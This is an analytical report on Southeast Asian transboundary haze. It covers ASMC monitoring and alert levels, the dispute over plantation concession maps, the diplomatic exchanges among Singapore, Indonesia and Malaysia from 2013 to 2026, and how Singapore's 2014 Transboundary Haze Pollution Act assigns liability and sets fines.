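ASEAN set up ASMC in 1993 to work on weather and climate, and Singapore's meteorological service hosts it. The members gave it the task of monitoring fires and smoke in the southern part of the region in 1995 and in the north in 2002. Its staff now watch both areas around the clock and publish daily assessments, monthly reviews, seasonal outlooks up to three months ahead and the coordinates of each day's hotspots, country by country. They are also developing maps of burned land, which Lim describes as a way to follow trends in the total area rather than to outline particular burns exactly.

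ASMC forecasts where smoke will go using a computer model called NAME. The model releases many simulated particles at the fires and moves them with the forecast winds to estimate how much smoke will reach the ground in each place. Errors in the winds or in the estimated emissions cause errors in this estimate. ASMC has few ground stations to check it against, and satellite instruments measure particles in the whole column of air, not just the air people breathe.

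The method can show that smoke from southern Sumatra is reaching Singapore, but it is much weaker at separating one plantation's smoke from its neighbour's when hundreds of fires are feeding the same cloud. Singapore's National Environment Agency worded its statement to reflect this limit when it named seven companies in Indonesia on 16 October 2026. It said there were indications that smoke from their land "could have moved" to Singapore, according to AsiaOne's *NEA issues notices to 7 firms in Indonesia linked to fires* (2026).

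The centre uses its forecasts and hotspot counts to set a public alert level. Level 0 means no cross-border smoke, level 1 marks the dry season, level 2 means an increasing risk of transboundary haze, and level 3 means a high risk of severe haze. In 2026 ASMC moved the southern region to level 1 on 10 July, level 2 on 3 August and level 3 on 26 August. ASMC's *Review of Regional Haze Situation for October 2026* (2026) records that the centre lowered the alert to level 2 only on 29 October, once showers had returned and hotspots had fallen.

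The alert thresholds used to be numerical. Malay Mail (2016) reported a level 2 alert after more than 150 hotspots on two consecutive days, and Malay Mail (2019) gave the level 3 threshold as 250. Forecasters now seem to rely more on judgement. ASMC's *Alert Levels* lists a level 2 alert in July 2025 after only 79 and 65 hotspots in Sumatra, when some smoke had already drifted into Peninsular Malaysia.

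The alerts of August 2026 show the same approach. ASMC counted 593 hotspots in Kalimantan and Sumatra over the two days before the level 2 alert. For level 3, the figures in ASMC's *Activation of Alert Level 3 for the Southern ASEAN Region* (2026) add up to 623, hardly more. But the smoke was now thick and moving north out of West Kalimantan. This is a sensible way to warn people, but it sets no number of hotspots at which a source state must accept that it has a regional emergency.

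At alert level 3, the highest, the procedures on the ASEAN Haze Portal call for an extensive national response, including ground crews, water bombing and cloud seeding. Governments are to report daily on the fires and their response, with a map of where the smoke is heading. The alert also activates the joint emergency procedure and mobilises a panel of ASEAN fire and haze experts. But foreign crews still need the source state's consent. Indonesia declined crews from Singapore in October 2026, when level 3 was in force for all but the last days of the month.

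### The dispute over concession maps

A state cannot legally stop foreign satellites from observing its land. The United Nations General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing give the observed state access to the data but no veto. Indonesia therefore cannot keep the location of its fires secret. There is no equivalent openness about AI incidents. In September 2019 Indonesia's environment minister suggested that some of the haze over Malaysia came from Malaysian fires. ASMC figures from that season, published by Malaysiakini, showed 1,307 hotspots in Sumatra and Kalimantan and 21 in Malaysia.

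ASMC reports these figures by island or country and never by company, which probably helps explain why its work has survived in an organisation so wary of public judgement. To link a fire's coordinates to a company, an investigator needs a concession map showing who held the land when it burned. In Indonesia, the forestry ministry keeps the maps for pulpwood and timber, while the land ministry and the districts hold most of the records for oil palm. Foreign governments can obtain the current versions only if these offices release them.

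During the record smoke of June 2013, Singapore's environment minister telephoned his Indonesian counterpart to ask for company names and concession maps, according to Reuters' *Singapore pressures Indonesia to identify firms behind haze* (2013). Singapore then built a joint monitoring system to overlay hotspots and high-resolution images on concession boundaries, and offered it to Indonesia and Malaysia for a trial. Eco-Business' *Singapore to share new haze monitoring system with KL and Jakarta* noted that the system would identify culprits only if the governments agreed to share digitised maps. ASEAN's leaders approved the system that October, on the understanding that governments would share the maps with each other but not with the public.

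Even that restricted exchange stalled. On 25 October 2015, four weeks after Indonesia had agreed to provide information on companies, Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) was still waiting for an answer to its "repeated requests" for the information. In 2016 Singapore's environment minister announced another agreement to share information. He called it a big achievement because there had been resistance to sharing "even anonymous information", but he could not say how or when it would be shared.

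The companies were no more forthcoming. In 2013 the members of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an industry body that certifies plantations, agreed to publish growers' concession maps. Three years later, Eco-Business' *Singapore, Indonesia jostle over anti-haze measures* reported that the growers still had not done so. Malaysian companies said officials had told them that secrecy laws forbade it. Environmental groups disputed this, and the Malaysian government did not comment. Indonesian companies said their own government was preventing them. When Indonesia's land minister said he saw no problem with companies sharing their maps, the Indonesian companies replied that they would wait for their Malaysian competitors.

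Indonesia has withheld maps from its own citizens too, so non-interference does not fully explain its secrecy. In 2017 the country's Supreme Court upheld an order to release plantation permit records to an Indonesian environmental group, but for years the land ministry did not hand them over. *Government accused of limiting access to forestry data amid raging wildfires* (Hanung, 2026) reports that in October 2026, with fires still burning, the forestry ministry threatened criminal charges against people who copied or used its geospatial data without permission. Officials who issued overlapping or irregular permits have reasons to avoid publicity whoever is asking. Non-interference gives the government a respectable reason to refuse foreigners, but removing the norm would not by itself make the records public.

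Independent platforms got around part of the problem. The World Resources Institute (WRI) developed Global Forest Watch Fires with partners including Google and Indonesia's own agency for reducing emissions from deforestation. The platform put fire alerts, concession boundaries and wind direction on one public map, much the same overlay that Singapore had spent a year asking for. Eco-Business' *Fires spread across Indonesia as parliament approves haze treaty* reported that in a week of September 2014 the map showed 885 high-confidence alerts in Sumatra and Kalimantan, 66 per cent of them inside oil palm, logging or pulpwood concessions. Anyone could also see which concessions had the most alerts.

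The 66 per cent figure covers only one week and counts alerts, not burned area or smoke. Concessions cover a large share of the lowlands, so many alerts would fall inside them even if fires broke out at random. The boundary data were also incomplete, since the Roundtable had published the boundaries of its certified plantations in June 2014 but not those of growers' uncertified land.

Outdated maps are a lasting weakness of these platforms, because companies sell land, permits lapse, and districts redraw boundaries. *Why is it difficult to identify companies linked to fires?* (Begum, 2026) reports that environmental groups still describe the lack of current maps as their main obstacle. Greenpeace Indonesia told Begum that official fire data are usually broken down only by province or district. Greenpeace has assembled its own database of concessions, while WRI Indonesia and WALHI, an Indonesian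 environmental network, combine satellite images and the government's fire monitoring with concession data from another public platform. Singapore's agency also used open sources and concession maps to select its companies in 2026. A company identified this way can respond that the boundary is wrong, and only the ministry that drew the boundary can settle the dispute.

### From a mapped fire to a responsible company

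Even a perfect map would show only whose land burned. The company's workers may have lit the fire, or a contractor may have lit it to save money. A farmer who lives on the concession may have been clearing a field. The fire may also have started on neighbouring land, since flames cross a boundary easily and peat fires can cross it underground. If NOAA-20 detects a small fire near the edge of one concession at midday and a large one across two concessions that night, the images alone may not show where it began. Satellites that take images more often can narrow down when it started, but their infrared pixels are about two kilometres wide.

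Farmers on company land often make it harder to identify who set a fire. When David Gaveau and colleagues mapped the fires of June 2013 in Riau, just over half of the burned area was inside concessions, but communities also occupied about 60 per cent of that land. Some had farmed there before the company arrived, and others had moved in later. Where companies and farmers are in conflict, each may have a motive to burn and to blame the other. A company can also use the farmers' presence to excuse fires that suited it.

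Investigators therefore have to visit the site, question witnesses and examine work orders and firefighting records. Singapore's officials cannot do this in Sumatra without permission, so Indonesian agencies have to do it. In August 2026 Indonesia's environment ministry used satellite images to identify 42 companies whose concessions had a high potential for fire. It then found fires covering 11,047 hectares on the land of 19 of them, according to Kontan's *Indonesia Inspects 19 Companies Linked to Wildfires, Official Says*. The ministry still had to find out whether anyone had lit the fires deliberately.

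An official told reporters that one form of liability does not depend on the cause of a fire, because a company is strictly liable for any fire within its concession. Singapore's haze law similarly presumes a link between a company and land that certain maps show as its own. Such rules remove much of the need to find out who started a fire, but they make accurate maps even more important, because a wrong boundary would make the wrong company liable.

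Repeated fires can help show that a company allowed burning, even if nobody can prove who started it. *Local, foreign firms own largest burned concessions in Kalimantan* (Hanung, 2026) reports that studies have found fires inside company concessions since 2006. A company whose land burns every few years has had time to build watchtowers, block canals and hire crews. But repeated fires could also reflect an unresolved land conflict or peat that an earlier owner drained, so they are better evidence of negligence than of arson.

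By late October the ministry was investigating at least 356 companies over fires in and next to their concessions (Antara News, *Indonesia probes 356 companies over forest, land fires*, 2026). The police recommended that the government revoke the permits of 23 companies (Antara News, *Indonesian police urge license revocation for 23 firms over fires*, 2026). These cases show that the source state can connect fires to companies when it wants to. But neither an investigation nor a recommendation establishes guilt, and cases can stall. Jikalahari, an environmental group in Riau, mapped 583 hectares of burned peat inside concessions in 2026 and took the evidence to the national police because the provincial police had not yet resolved the group's report from the year before (*Jikalahari reports 583 hectares of peatland burned inside corporate concessions in Riau*, 2026).

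### What governments added in 2026

The fires of 2026 led to several new promises to share information. In August, Malaysia and Indonesia agreed to exchange data on hotspots, according to The Star's *Cooperation vital in haze battle* (2026). This added little, since both could already download hotspot coordinates from ASMC. Their plan to open their airspace to each other's cloud-seeding flights was probably more useful.

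In November Indonesia's disaster agency announced it was building a system to link satellite fire tracking to concession maps, according to Antara News' *Govt builds spatial tracking system to target concession wildfires* (2026). This is close to what Singapore proposed in 2013, except that Indonesia would control both the maps and the results. The system could speed up Indonesian investigations considerably. Neighbours would benefit directly only if Indonesia gave them access.

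Indonesia's joint task force with Singapore goes further because it covers companies as well as fires. The two foreign ministers agreed on the Joint Task Force on Strengthening Business Responsibilities in Jakarta on 27 October. *Indonesian ministers map out scope of joint task force with Singapore* (Arshad, 2026) reports that it is meant to share information and financial intelligence, gather evidence across the border and, where possible, recover assets from companies responsible for fires. Singapore offered data on companies linked to the fires, and Indonesia welcomed the offer.

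That welcome is a change from 2016, when Indonesia's environment and forestry minister said, "We certainly don't rely on data and information derived from other countries" in legal cases. Arrmanatha Nasir, the foreign minister who agreed to the task force, protested that year as the ministry's spokesman when Singapore pursued an Indonesian executive.

The task force's design helps explain why he could accept it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that each government will act within its own jurisdiction (Baharudin, 2026, *Singapore, Indonesia to move quickly on joint haze task force*). The task force targets private companies, so neither government has to judge the other's conduct. Each also has something the other needs. Singapore can trace owners, lenders and bank accounts in a financial centre where some plantation groups list their shares, while Indonesia has the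 concession maps and the burned land. Yet so far only Singapore has made a specific offer of data. The ministers did not list concession maps among the things to exchange, although "information-sharing" is broad enough to include them.

On 28 October the two governments had not yet decided who would sit on the task force. Indonesian ministers, including those for forestry and the environment, met finance ministry officials on 3 November to discuss its scope. By early December, no prosecution, asset seizure or exchange of maps through the task force had become public. It was then less than six weeks old, and financial investigations usually take much longer.

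Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed extending the idea before there were any results. *Regional platform to tackle haze among ways for ASEAN to manage differences* (Tham, 2026) reports that at the ASEAN summit in Manila on 15 November, he called for a regional platform to coordinate and share information on companies behind the fires. He suggested building on the task force and also mentioned the haze coordinating centre, which has still not opened. "Fires can happen in any country in ASEAN," he said, which tactfully avoided singling out Indonesia.

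A regional platform could identify companies that a two-country arrangement would miss, such as a Malaysian company that owns land in Kalimantan and borrows in Singapore. It would also include Malaysia, whose growers and government were half of the earlier dispute over maps. Singapore can put the proposal on the agenda when it chairs ASEAN in 2027, but Indonesia and Malaysia would each decide whether to share their concession maps on the platform.

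## Public criticism and private diplomacy between governments

Singapore and Malaysia could not force Indonesia to hand over its maps or put out its fires, but they could complain. Singapore criticised Indonesia publicly during the severe haze of 2013, 2015 and 2026, while Malaysia tried to settle matters in 2026 through visits and telephone calls. Indonesian leaders responded with apologies, insults, new agencies and, at one point, a quarrel about natural gas. It is much harder to establish which of these responses the complaints caused.

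### How naming and shaming works

Political scientists call public criticism of this kind naming and shaming. An accuser publicises what a government or company has done, hoping that some audience will put pressure on it. A president may not care what a foreign minister thinks of him, but he will care if voters, investors or allies hear the accusation and believe it, so the accuser has to be credible. The accused also has to be able to fix the problem. Smoke depends partly on drought, which a government cannot end, so a complaint about smoke in general is weaker than a complaint that officials have ignored a particular burned concession.

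Singapore can speak credibly about the smoke, because its residents breathe it and anyone can check the satellite data, but less credibly about the causes, because it lacks the maps and the evidence from the ground. It also has little influence over Indonesian voters, whose opinion matters most to Indonesian leaders. Tan (2015), in *Indonesian Fires Spread an Ill Wind*, wrote that Indonesia tends to see Singapore as a younger brother, and recalled that a former Indonesian president had called it "a little red dot". Public criticism from a small, rich neighbour may make Indonesians side with their own government.

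A company answers to customers, lenders and shareholders, many of them outside Indonesia, who can take their money elsewhere. It also controls its own canals, fire crews and suppliers, so it can act on criticism. And because non-interference protects states, a minister who criticises a pulp company can say he is not judging another ASEAN member.

Years of campaigning by Greenpeace, which persuaded customers such as the toymaker Mattel to avoid products from Asia Pulp and Paper (APP), led APP to promise in February 2013 that its suppliers would stop clearing natural forest. APP is one of the largest paper producers in the world. In 2015 Singapore's supermarkets stopped selling its products while the authorities investigated it and four other companies over fires. Tan, a shopper affected by the boycott, doubted that it would do much about the burning. Eleven years later, APP was under scrutiny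 for much the same reason. In October 2026 Singapore's investigators found that it was buying from three companies that had received official notices over the haze, according to AsiaOne's *'Shiver in our shoes?* (2026). A notice does not prove guilt, and APP may have changed suppliers in the meantime.

### The exchanges of 2013 and 2015

In June 2013 Vivian Balakrishnan, then Singapore's environment minister, declared that no country or corporation had the right to pollute the air at the expense of Singaporeans' health. Agung Laksono, the Indonesian minister coordinating the response, told reporters that Singapore was behaving "like a child". But on 24 June, three days after Singapore's record pollution reading, President Yudhoyono apologised to Singapore and Malaysia and distanced himself from his officials' remarks. His government sent more soldiers and aircraft to the fires, and in July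 it promised to seek ratification of the haze agreement.

Public criticism probably helped bring about the apology, which followed within days, though Malaysia's declaration of an emergency in Johor the day before the apology must have added to the pressure. The criticism explains the ratification less well, because parliament approved the treaty almost fifteen months after the apology, when the smoke had long since cleared.

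The 2015 exchange was harsher. In September K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's foreign minister, accused Indonesia of "complete disregard for our people, and their own", as Tan reported. Indonesia's vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, complained that year that neighbouring countries grumbled about one month of haze but never thanked Indonesia for eleven months of clean air. Unlike Yudhoyono, President Joko Widodo did not apologise.

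Yet Widodo also visited the worst-hit areas, deployed thousands of soldiers and accepted foreign help. *Singapore to pursue firms over fires, despite Indonesian ire* (Perry, 2016) reports that by May 2016 his government had created an agency to restore peatland and announced that it would grant no new land for oil palm. These measures hurt a powerful industry, so they count as action and not just words.

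Singapore's criticism may not have caused them, because Widodo had ample reason to act without it. The fires had cost the Indonesian economy $16 billion, by the estimate Perry cites, and had made very many Indonesians ill. The United Nations climate conference that opened in Paris that November also gave him a much bigger foreign audience than Singapore.

Indonesia did not change its position at all on the concession maps, the matter Singapore had raised most specifically. By mid-2016 the two governments were also arguing about Singapore's haze law, after a Singapore court issued a warrant for an Indonesian company director. Indonesia's environment minister, Siti Nurbaya Bakar, said she would review her ministry's cooperation with Singapore. "Singapore cannot step further into Indonesia's legal domain," she told reporters. Singapore's ambassador answered that the law did not target any country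 or its sovereignty. Singapore considered the distinction between a company and its home state obvious, but Jakarta did not accept it when the company's director was an Indonesian citizen.

### The row of October 2026

On 10 October 2026, Syahganda Nainggolan, the head of Indonesia's Government Communications Agency, defended his country against complaints about the smoke. *Haze, Haze go away* (Son, 2026) quotes him as saying that the fires were "beyond human error; this is truly nature". He then repeated Kalla's argument in a new form. "When there is no haze, we send oxygen," he said, adding that the oxygen in Singapore and Malaysia came from Indonesian forests. People online ridiculed the claim, which is poor science, since a mature forest uses up roughly as much oxygen as it releases.

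Shanmugam, by now a senior minister responsible for national security, replied for Singapore on 19 October. Abdullah (2026), in *Singapore appreciates efforts by Prabowo and his administration to solve haze issue*, reports that he called the remark disappointing and the smoke "entirely preventable". "Frankly, it is not right to say this," he said, when the whole region was suffering, Indonesians most of all, because companies had broken Indonesian rules. According to AsiaOne's *'It's not right to say this'* (2026), he also blamed companies pursuing profits and rejected the idea that the haze was simply an act of nature.

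But Shanmugam was careful not to criticise Indonesia's president, Prabowo. He doubted that many Indonesian officials shared Syahganda's view, and he described some of Prabowo's steps as "quite unprecedented", including an order against slash-and-burn clearing on peat and a new head for the disaster agency. When reporters asked whether legal action against Indonesian companies might damage relations, he replied, "Shiver in our shoes before we take any action to protect our own people?" He argued that Singapore's measures were in line with Prabowo's own policy, and said they would put pressure on the companies' profits, their access to finance and their standing with investors.

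In 2015 the same man had accused Indonesia itself. His approach in 2026 should have been easier for Jakarta to accept, because it gave the president credit and left him free to join in criticising the companies. But within days, politicians from the three countries were arguing about responsibility for the fires. *Ministers up ante in RI-Singapore row* (Tanamal and Karyza, 2026) reports that a senior Indonesian minister then attacked Singapore over a cut in gas supplies. By 30 October an Indonesian minister was accusing Singapore of reselling liquefied natural gas it had bought from Indonesia, according to The Star's *Indonesia minister accuses Singapore of reselling LNG* (2026).

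Some of this anger among politicians in Jakarta may have been a reaction to Singapore's legal notices, which had gone out three days before Shanmugam spoke, rather than to his words. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Indonesian political rhetoric targeting neighbours aimed at distracting from domestic pressures* (2026) attributed the remarks to domestic frustration, economic nationalism and posturing, and warned against reading too much into them. *Nationalist rhetoric clouds Indonesia’s haze accountability* (Lai, 2026) describes concern that the government was using nationalist feeling to deflect criticism of its response to the fires.

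Not all Indonesians supported the government. In a Jakarta Post opinion article, *Indonesia needs to fight fires, not its neighbors*, Alexandra and Julianto (2026) objected to "weaponizing gas pipes and subsea cables" and called for the countries to put out the fires together.

The two foreign ministers eased tensions when they met in Jakarta on 27 October and agreed on the joint task force. Indonesia's minister, Arrmanatha Nasir, spoke of a "good neighbor" policy of mutual responsibility and respect, according to Tanamal (2026), in *Indonesia, Singapore to work together on regional haze*. Balakrishnan, who had led Singapore's public complaints in 2013 and was now its foreign minister, said both countries had a "common commitment" to the sanctity of contracts, presumably referring to the gas dispute (CNA, 2026, *PM Wong, Prabowo committed to ‘do what is necessary’*). The ministers made more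 progress in a day than their colleagues had in two weeks of public argument, but the truce was incomplete, as the accusation about reselling gas came after the meeting.

### Malaysia's quiet approach

Son calls Malaysia's method "'pak' to 'pak'", after the polite form of address for an older man in Malay and Indonesian. On 18 September Deputy Prime Minister Zahid Hamidi visited Prabowo at his home outside Jakarta and offered an aircraft, three helicopters and 52 firefighting personnel. Prabowo accepted and acknowledged that "the impact is felt by our neighbours", according to The Straits Times' *Indonesian President Prabowo accepts Malaysia’s offer to help fight Kalimantan forest fires* (2026). Malaysia had obtained an admission and a promise a month before Shanmugam spoke.

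Malaysia then had trouble turning the promise into a deployment. On 7 October officials were still negotiating where the team would work. The next day Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he had personally contacted Prabowo, who had "agreed to take the necessary steps" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia PM Anwar personally contacts Indonesian President Prabowo over haze crisis*, 2026). Two days later the government's spokesman said no reply had arrived through the foreign ministry (AsiaOne, *Malaysia awaits Indonesia's response on haze operation as talks continue*, 2026).

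By 15 October the smoke was so thick that Malaysia's helicopters could not fly. Foreign Minister Mohamad Hasan put visibility at under 50 metres and said a Japanese team had pulled out because it could not reach the fires. Friendly relations had secured quick agreement, but much of the time when the help would have been most useful passed in the four weeks that followed. EconoTimes' *Malaysia Awaits Full Response on Firefighting Aid to Indonesia* (2026) reports that Malaysia was still waiting on 23 October to learn what support Indonesia would accept.

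Mohamad nevertheless ruled out anything stronger. He said that legal action "would mean we were prepared to sever relations" and called a diplomatic note a last resort, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia has no plans to take legal action or issue diplomatic note* (2026). He overstated the danger. A diplomatic note is a formal written message that governments routinely send one another, and Malaysia and Indonesia took their island dispute to the International Court of Justice without breaking off relations.

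Instead, he proposed submitting a non-paper, a non-binding discussion document, at the coming ASEAN meetings. He wanted members to discuss haze as part of their work on natural disasters. That might well speed up assistance, because ASEAN already has a working disaster centre in Jakarta, while the haze coordinating centre has yet to open. But it would also bring Malaysia close to Syahganda's position that the fires were natural, and shift attention from the companies and officials who could have prevented them.

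Malaysian ministers gave two reasons for their caution. The first was that the haze agreement provides no way to enforce it against a source state (Wanpa and Mat Isa (2026), in *Malaysia utamakan diplomasi tangani jerebu rentas sempadan*). The second came in parliament on 5 November, when a deputy environment minister contrasted Malaysia's approach with Singapore's recent moves, which had reportedly hurt Singapore's ties with Indonesia (Dzulkarnain (2026), in *'Different' stance from Singapore*). Malaysia was probably also cautious because Malaysian companies own plantations in Indonesia and could easily have become the subject of the argument.

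Many Malaysians were unimpressed. The opposition complains in any bad haze year, but this time Lim Guan Eng, a member of parliament and former finance minister, urged the government to consider suing Indonesia for compensation if it would not cooperate with a permanent ASEAN firefighting force (AsiaOne's *Lim Guan Eng urges Malaysia to sue Indonesia over haze* (2026)). Others accused the government online of being weak. Quiet diplomacy is hard to defend against such charges because voters can't easily tell whether the government is making progress in private or doing nothing.

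Indonesia accepted Malaysia's offer of firefighters and declined Singapore's, but this is not a fair comparison of how well the two governments did. Malaysia made its offer in September, before the row and before the worst of the smoke.

### What Indonesia could fairly say

Indonesia had a reasonable case, although Syahganda made it badly. The drought was extreme, and even a well-run fire service would have struggled. But he could not sensibly claim that people had played no part when Indonesia's own environment ministry was looking into fires on company land.

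Indonesians were also the main victims. Prabowo told the ASEAN summit that 16 firefighters had died, according to CNA's *Indonesia President Prabowo apologises to Singapore, Malaysia over transboundary haze* (2026). An accusation of indifference is bound to sound unjust in a country whose firefighters have died fighting the fires. But the harm to Indonesians also strengthened the case against the government at home. Hanung (2026), in *Haze response draws ire at home and abroad*, reports allegations that the government had silenced public scrutiny and played down the scale of the fires.

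Indonesia's best argument was that the haze agreement places no specific obligations on the plantation companies' home states, a point its legislators had raised in 2008. Singapore's own actions support this argument. On 23 October, Son notes, it demanded documents from ten Singapore-registered companies about their links to Indonesian concessions. An Indonesian official could reasonably ask why Singapore was only now finding out what companies on its own register controlled. Foreign ownership makes the usual picture of one guilty state and two innocent ones too simple, though it does not excuse Indonesia, which licensed the land and polices it.

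### The apology in Manila

Prabowo apologised to Singapore and Malaysia at the summit on 15 November and promised a new body to strengthen fire prevention, Interaksyon reports. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, thanked him for Indonesia's efforts (CNN Indonesia's *KTT ASEAN, PM Singapura Terima Kasih ke Prabowo soal Atasi Karhutla* (2026)).

Prabowo's apology was welcome, but it is weak evidence of a change in conduct. Earlier Indonesian presidents apologised for haze in 1997, 2006 and 2013, and severe smoke returned each time. Prabowo also apologised after the pressure had eased, since the rain had returned by mid-November.

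The new body could be more useful, depending on its powers and how long it lasts. The mandate of the peat agency that Widodo created after the 2015 fires expired at the end of 2024, less than two years before the next disaster. A successor with a short mandate and no authority over the ministries and districts that license land would probably do little better.

### Did criticism change conduct?

| Year | Singapore's public criticism | What Indonesia did within months | Other likely causes |
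|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Environment minister condemned countries and companies that pollute | Apologised within days and promised ratification in July | Malaysia's emergency; ratification cost little |
| 2015 | Foreign minister accused Indonesia of disregard for people's health | Accepted foreign help, created a peat agency, stopped granting new oil palm land | Huge losses and illness at home; Paris climate conference |
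| 2026 | Senior minister blamed companies and praised the president | Agreed to a joint task force, apologised, promised a fire-prevention body | Singapore's legal notices; anger at home |

Singapore cannot claim credit for some of Indonesia's actions in 2026, because they came before Shanmugam's statement on 19 October. Indonesia began inspecting companies in August and accepted Malaysian help in September. Prabowo removed the head of the disaster agency on 15 October. Abdullah notes that this was the day after the official's younger brother was arrested over alleged corruption involving emergency relief funds, which is enough to explain the removal.

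If Shanmugam's speech had any effect, it was most likely the joint task force, which the ministers agreed on eight days later. But the legal notices may have mattered more than the speech, and Indonesia also had its own reasons to want Singapore's data on companies.

Research on human rights gives reason to expect such mixed results. A 2008 study by the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000, found that governments often improved some protections after foreign criticism while continuing or increasing other abuses. Indonesia's record on haze looks rather similar. It apologised and ratified the regional agreement, which required little of it, but withheld the concession maps.

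Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz tested the effect on public opinion more directly, in survey experiments about the Paris climate agreement published in 2022. Americans became more supportive of complying when they read that other countries had criticised the United States for falling short. The effect was strongest when the United States had kept some of its promises, and the government could weaken it by responding to the criticism. Indonesia had also kept some of its promises, and Syahganda's remark about oxygen was a clumsy attempt at such a response. But Indonesians may not react to criticism from Singapore as Americans in a survey react to criticism from foreign countries.

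Other work suggests that it matters who is criticizing. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied the United Nations' human rights reviews, in which governments make recommendations to one another, and found that governments accepted recommendations more readily from their strategic partners, although those partners were also gentler critics. This partly supports Malaysia's approach, but accepting a recommendation is not the same as carrying it out, as the case of Malaysia's helicopters illustrates.

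Jamie Gruffydd-Jones found that foreign criticism can lead Chinese citizens to defend their government, especially when the criticism comes from a rival and seems to attack the whole country. Indonesian politicians seem to have tried to provoke that reaction in the gas dispute, and Shanmugam seems to have tried to avoid it by praising Prabowo.

Most of this research concerns human rights, where the critic usually suffers no harm itself. Singapore was complaining about smoke in its own air, so Indonesia could not so easily dismiss the complaint as meddling. This may be why Indonesian presidents, who seldom apologise to foreigners, have apologised for the smoke.

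Public criticism seems to produce quick statements and high-level meetings. There is little sign that it produced the costlier measures of 2015 and 2016, which Indonesia's own losses can explain. It may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to Indonesian critics of the government, but it also let those critics' opponents focus on a foreign enemy. The concession maps are the clearest test, because Singapore has asked for them both publicly and privately since 2013. By early December 2026, Indonesia had not publicly agreed to share them.

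## Singapore's law against companies that cause haze from abroad

Although Singapore cannot make Indonesia release its concession maps, it can pass its own laws without Indonesia's agreement. In August 2014 its parliament passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, which makes companies liable for fires abroad that pollute Singapore's air. By November 2026 the law had led to no fines, and parliament rewrote much of it that month.

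### How the 2014 law works

A company can be tried under Singapore's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, 2014* only after the air quality index reaches a set number in some part of the country and stays at or above it, there or in another part, for at least the next 24 hours. The government set that number at 101 on the Pollutant Standards Index (PSI). Each PSI reading is an average over the previous 24 hours, so a single smoky afternoon is not enough to meet the condition.

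A company commits an offence if it causes or contributes to such haze, or condones someone else's burning that does. Condoning includes failing to prevent a fire that the company could reasonably have foreseen. The law also covers a company that takes part in managing another company whose land burns, so a parent company in Singapore can be guilty over its subsidiary's fire in Sumatra. Directors and managers are also personally liable unless they prove that they did not consent and took proper care.

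When Vivian Balakrishnan, then environment minister, introduced the bill, he admitted that any evidence linking a company to the smoke would be "circumstantial at best" (Singapore Government, 2014). The law therefore lets a court presume most of the links. Prosecutors must prove that there was haze in Singapore, that a fire was burning on certain land abroad at about the same time, and that satellite and weather data show its smoke moving towards Singapore. The court then presumes that this fire contributed to the haze, even if hundreds of others were burning. If a map shows that a company holds the land, the court also presumes that the map is correct and that the company caused or condoned the fire.

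The map must come from a foreign government, from someone answering a Singaporean demand for information, or from a source that Singapore's regulations recognise. An environmental group's map may help officials choose suspects, but it does not necessarily trigger the presumption. Since Indonesia has not agreed to share its maps, a demand for information is probably the best way to get one. A parent company in Singapore is likely to have maps of its subsidiary's land.

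A company can rebut the presumptions or prove a defence. One defence is that the haze came solely from war or from a natural disaster so exceptional that no amount of care could have avoided its effects. A drought would rarely meet this test, because people usually light the fires. Another defence is that an outsider lit the fire without the company's knowledge or against its wishes. This defence fails if the person who lit it was an employee, a contractor or a farmer with customary rights who had a farming arrangement with the company. A company accused of condoning a fire has to prove that it took all reasonable measures to prevent and stop it.

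Yee Jenn Jong, an opposition member of parliament, warned in 2014 that shifting the burden of proof is harder on a defendant when the evidence is overseas. This is true, but the company usually has much better access to that evidence than the prosecutor, since it employs the fire crews and keeps the work orders. A commentary from RSIS (2015), a Singaporean school of international studies, called the law's presumptions "tenuous" and argued that cooperation with Indonesia would reduce the need for them.

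Singapore's National Environment Agency can act before any trial. If a fire abroad is likely to send smoke towards Singapore, the agency can issue a preventive measures notice requiring a company to send firefighters, stop burning or submit a plan. Ignoring this notice was not an offence in itself under the 2014 law, but it increased the fine if a court later convicted the company over the haze. The agency can also demand documents and information. Refusing carried a fine of at most S$5,000, a month in prison or both, although a court could also order compliance. A company that might be fined S$2 million if it answered honestly therefore had a financial reason to refuse.

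People in Singapore can also sue a company for illness, damaged property or lost income, and the law sets no limit on damages. But a person with asthma would have to show that the haze caused a particular attack, and would probably spend more on lawyers than the claim was worth. A hotel or an airline with large, documented losses would have a better reason to sue.

### A worked example

Suppose a company holds a pulpwood concession in South Sumatra, and satellites detect a peat fire there on a Sunday. The wind is blowing towards Singapore, so the agency immediately sends the company a preventive notice. The PSI in western Singapore reaches 101 at 8 a.m. on Monday and stays at or above that level until 8 p.m. on Friday. The episode meets the 24-hour test on Tuesday morning.

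The 2014 law allowed a fine of up to S$100,000 for every day or part of a day of haze. The maximum for five days would have been S$500,000. If the company had ignored the notice on three of those days, the court could have added S$50,000 for each, bringing the total to S$650,000.

The fine may be less than the company saved by burning. If clearing land with machines cost S$300 more per hectare than burning it, burning 3,000 hectares would have saved S$900,000. The actual saving varies with the land, but the fine depended on the number of smoky days in Singapore, not on how much land a company had cleared.

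The law also capped the total fine at S$2 million, which a company would reach after 20 days of haze, or on the fourteenth day if it was also ignoring a notice. Balakrishnan said the daily formula was meant to encourage companies to put fires out quickly. But peat can smoulder for weeks, and once a company had reached the cap, another day of smoke added nothing to its fine. *Making haze crimes pay*, a commentary from SIIA, the think tank that Simon Tay chairs, doubted that the fine would deter companies, although the government had already raised it from a proposed S$300,000.

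### Regulating conduct abroad

Balakrishnan told parliament that Singapore did not claim authority over conduct abroad lightly, and he justified the claim by the objective territorial principle. Under this principle, a state may apply its law to an act that begins abroad and is completed on its own territory. In the usual example, a gunman fires across a border and kills someone, and the state where the victim dies can try him. Smoke fits the principle fairly well, because the harm the 2014 law punishes is unhealthy air in Singapore.

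A 1927 case shows both this freedom and its limit. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no rule against the prosecution, partly because the collision's effects occurred on the Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it.

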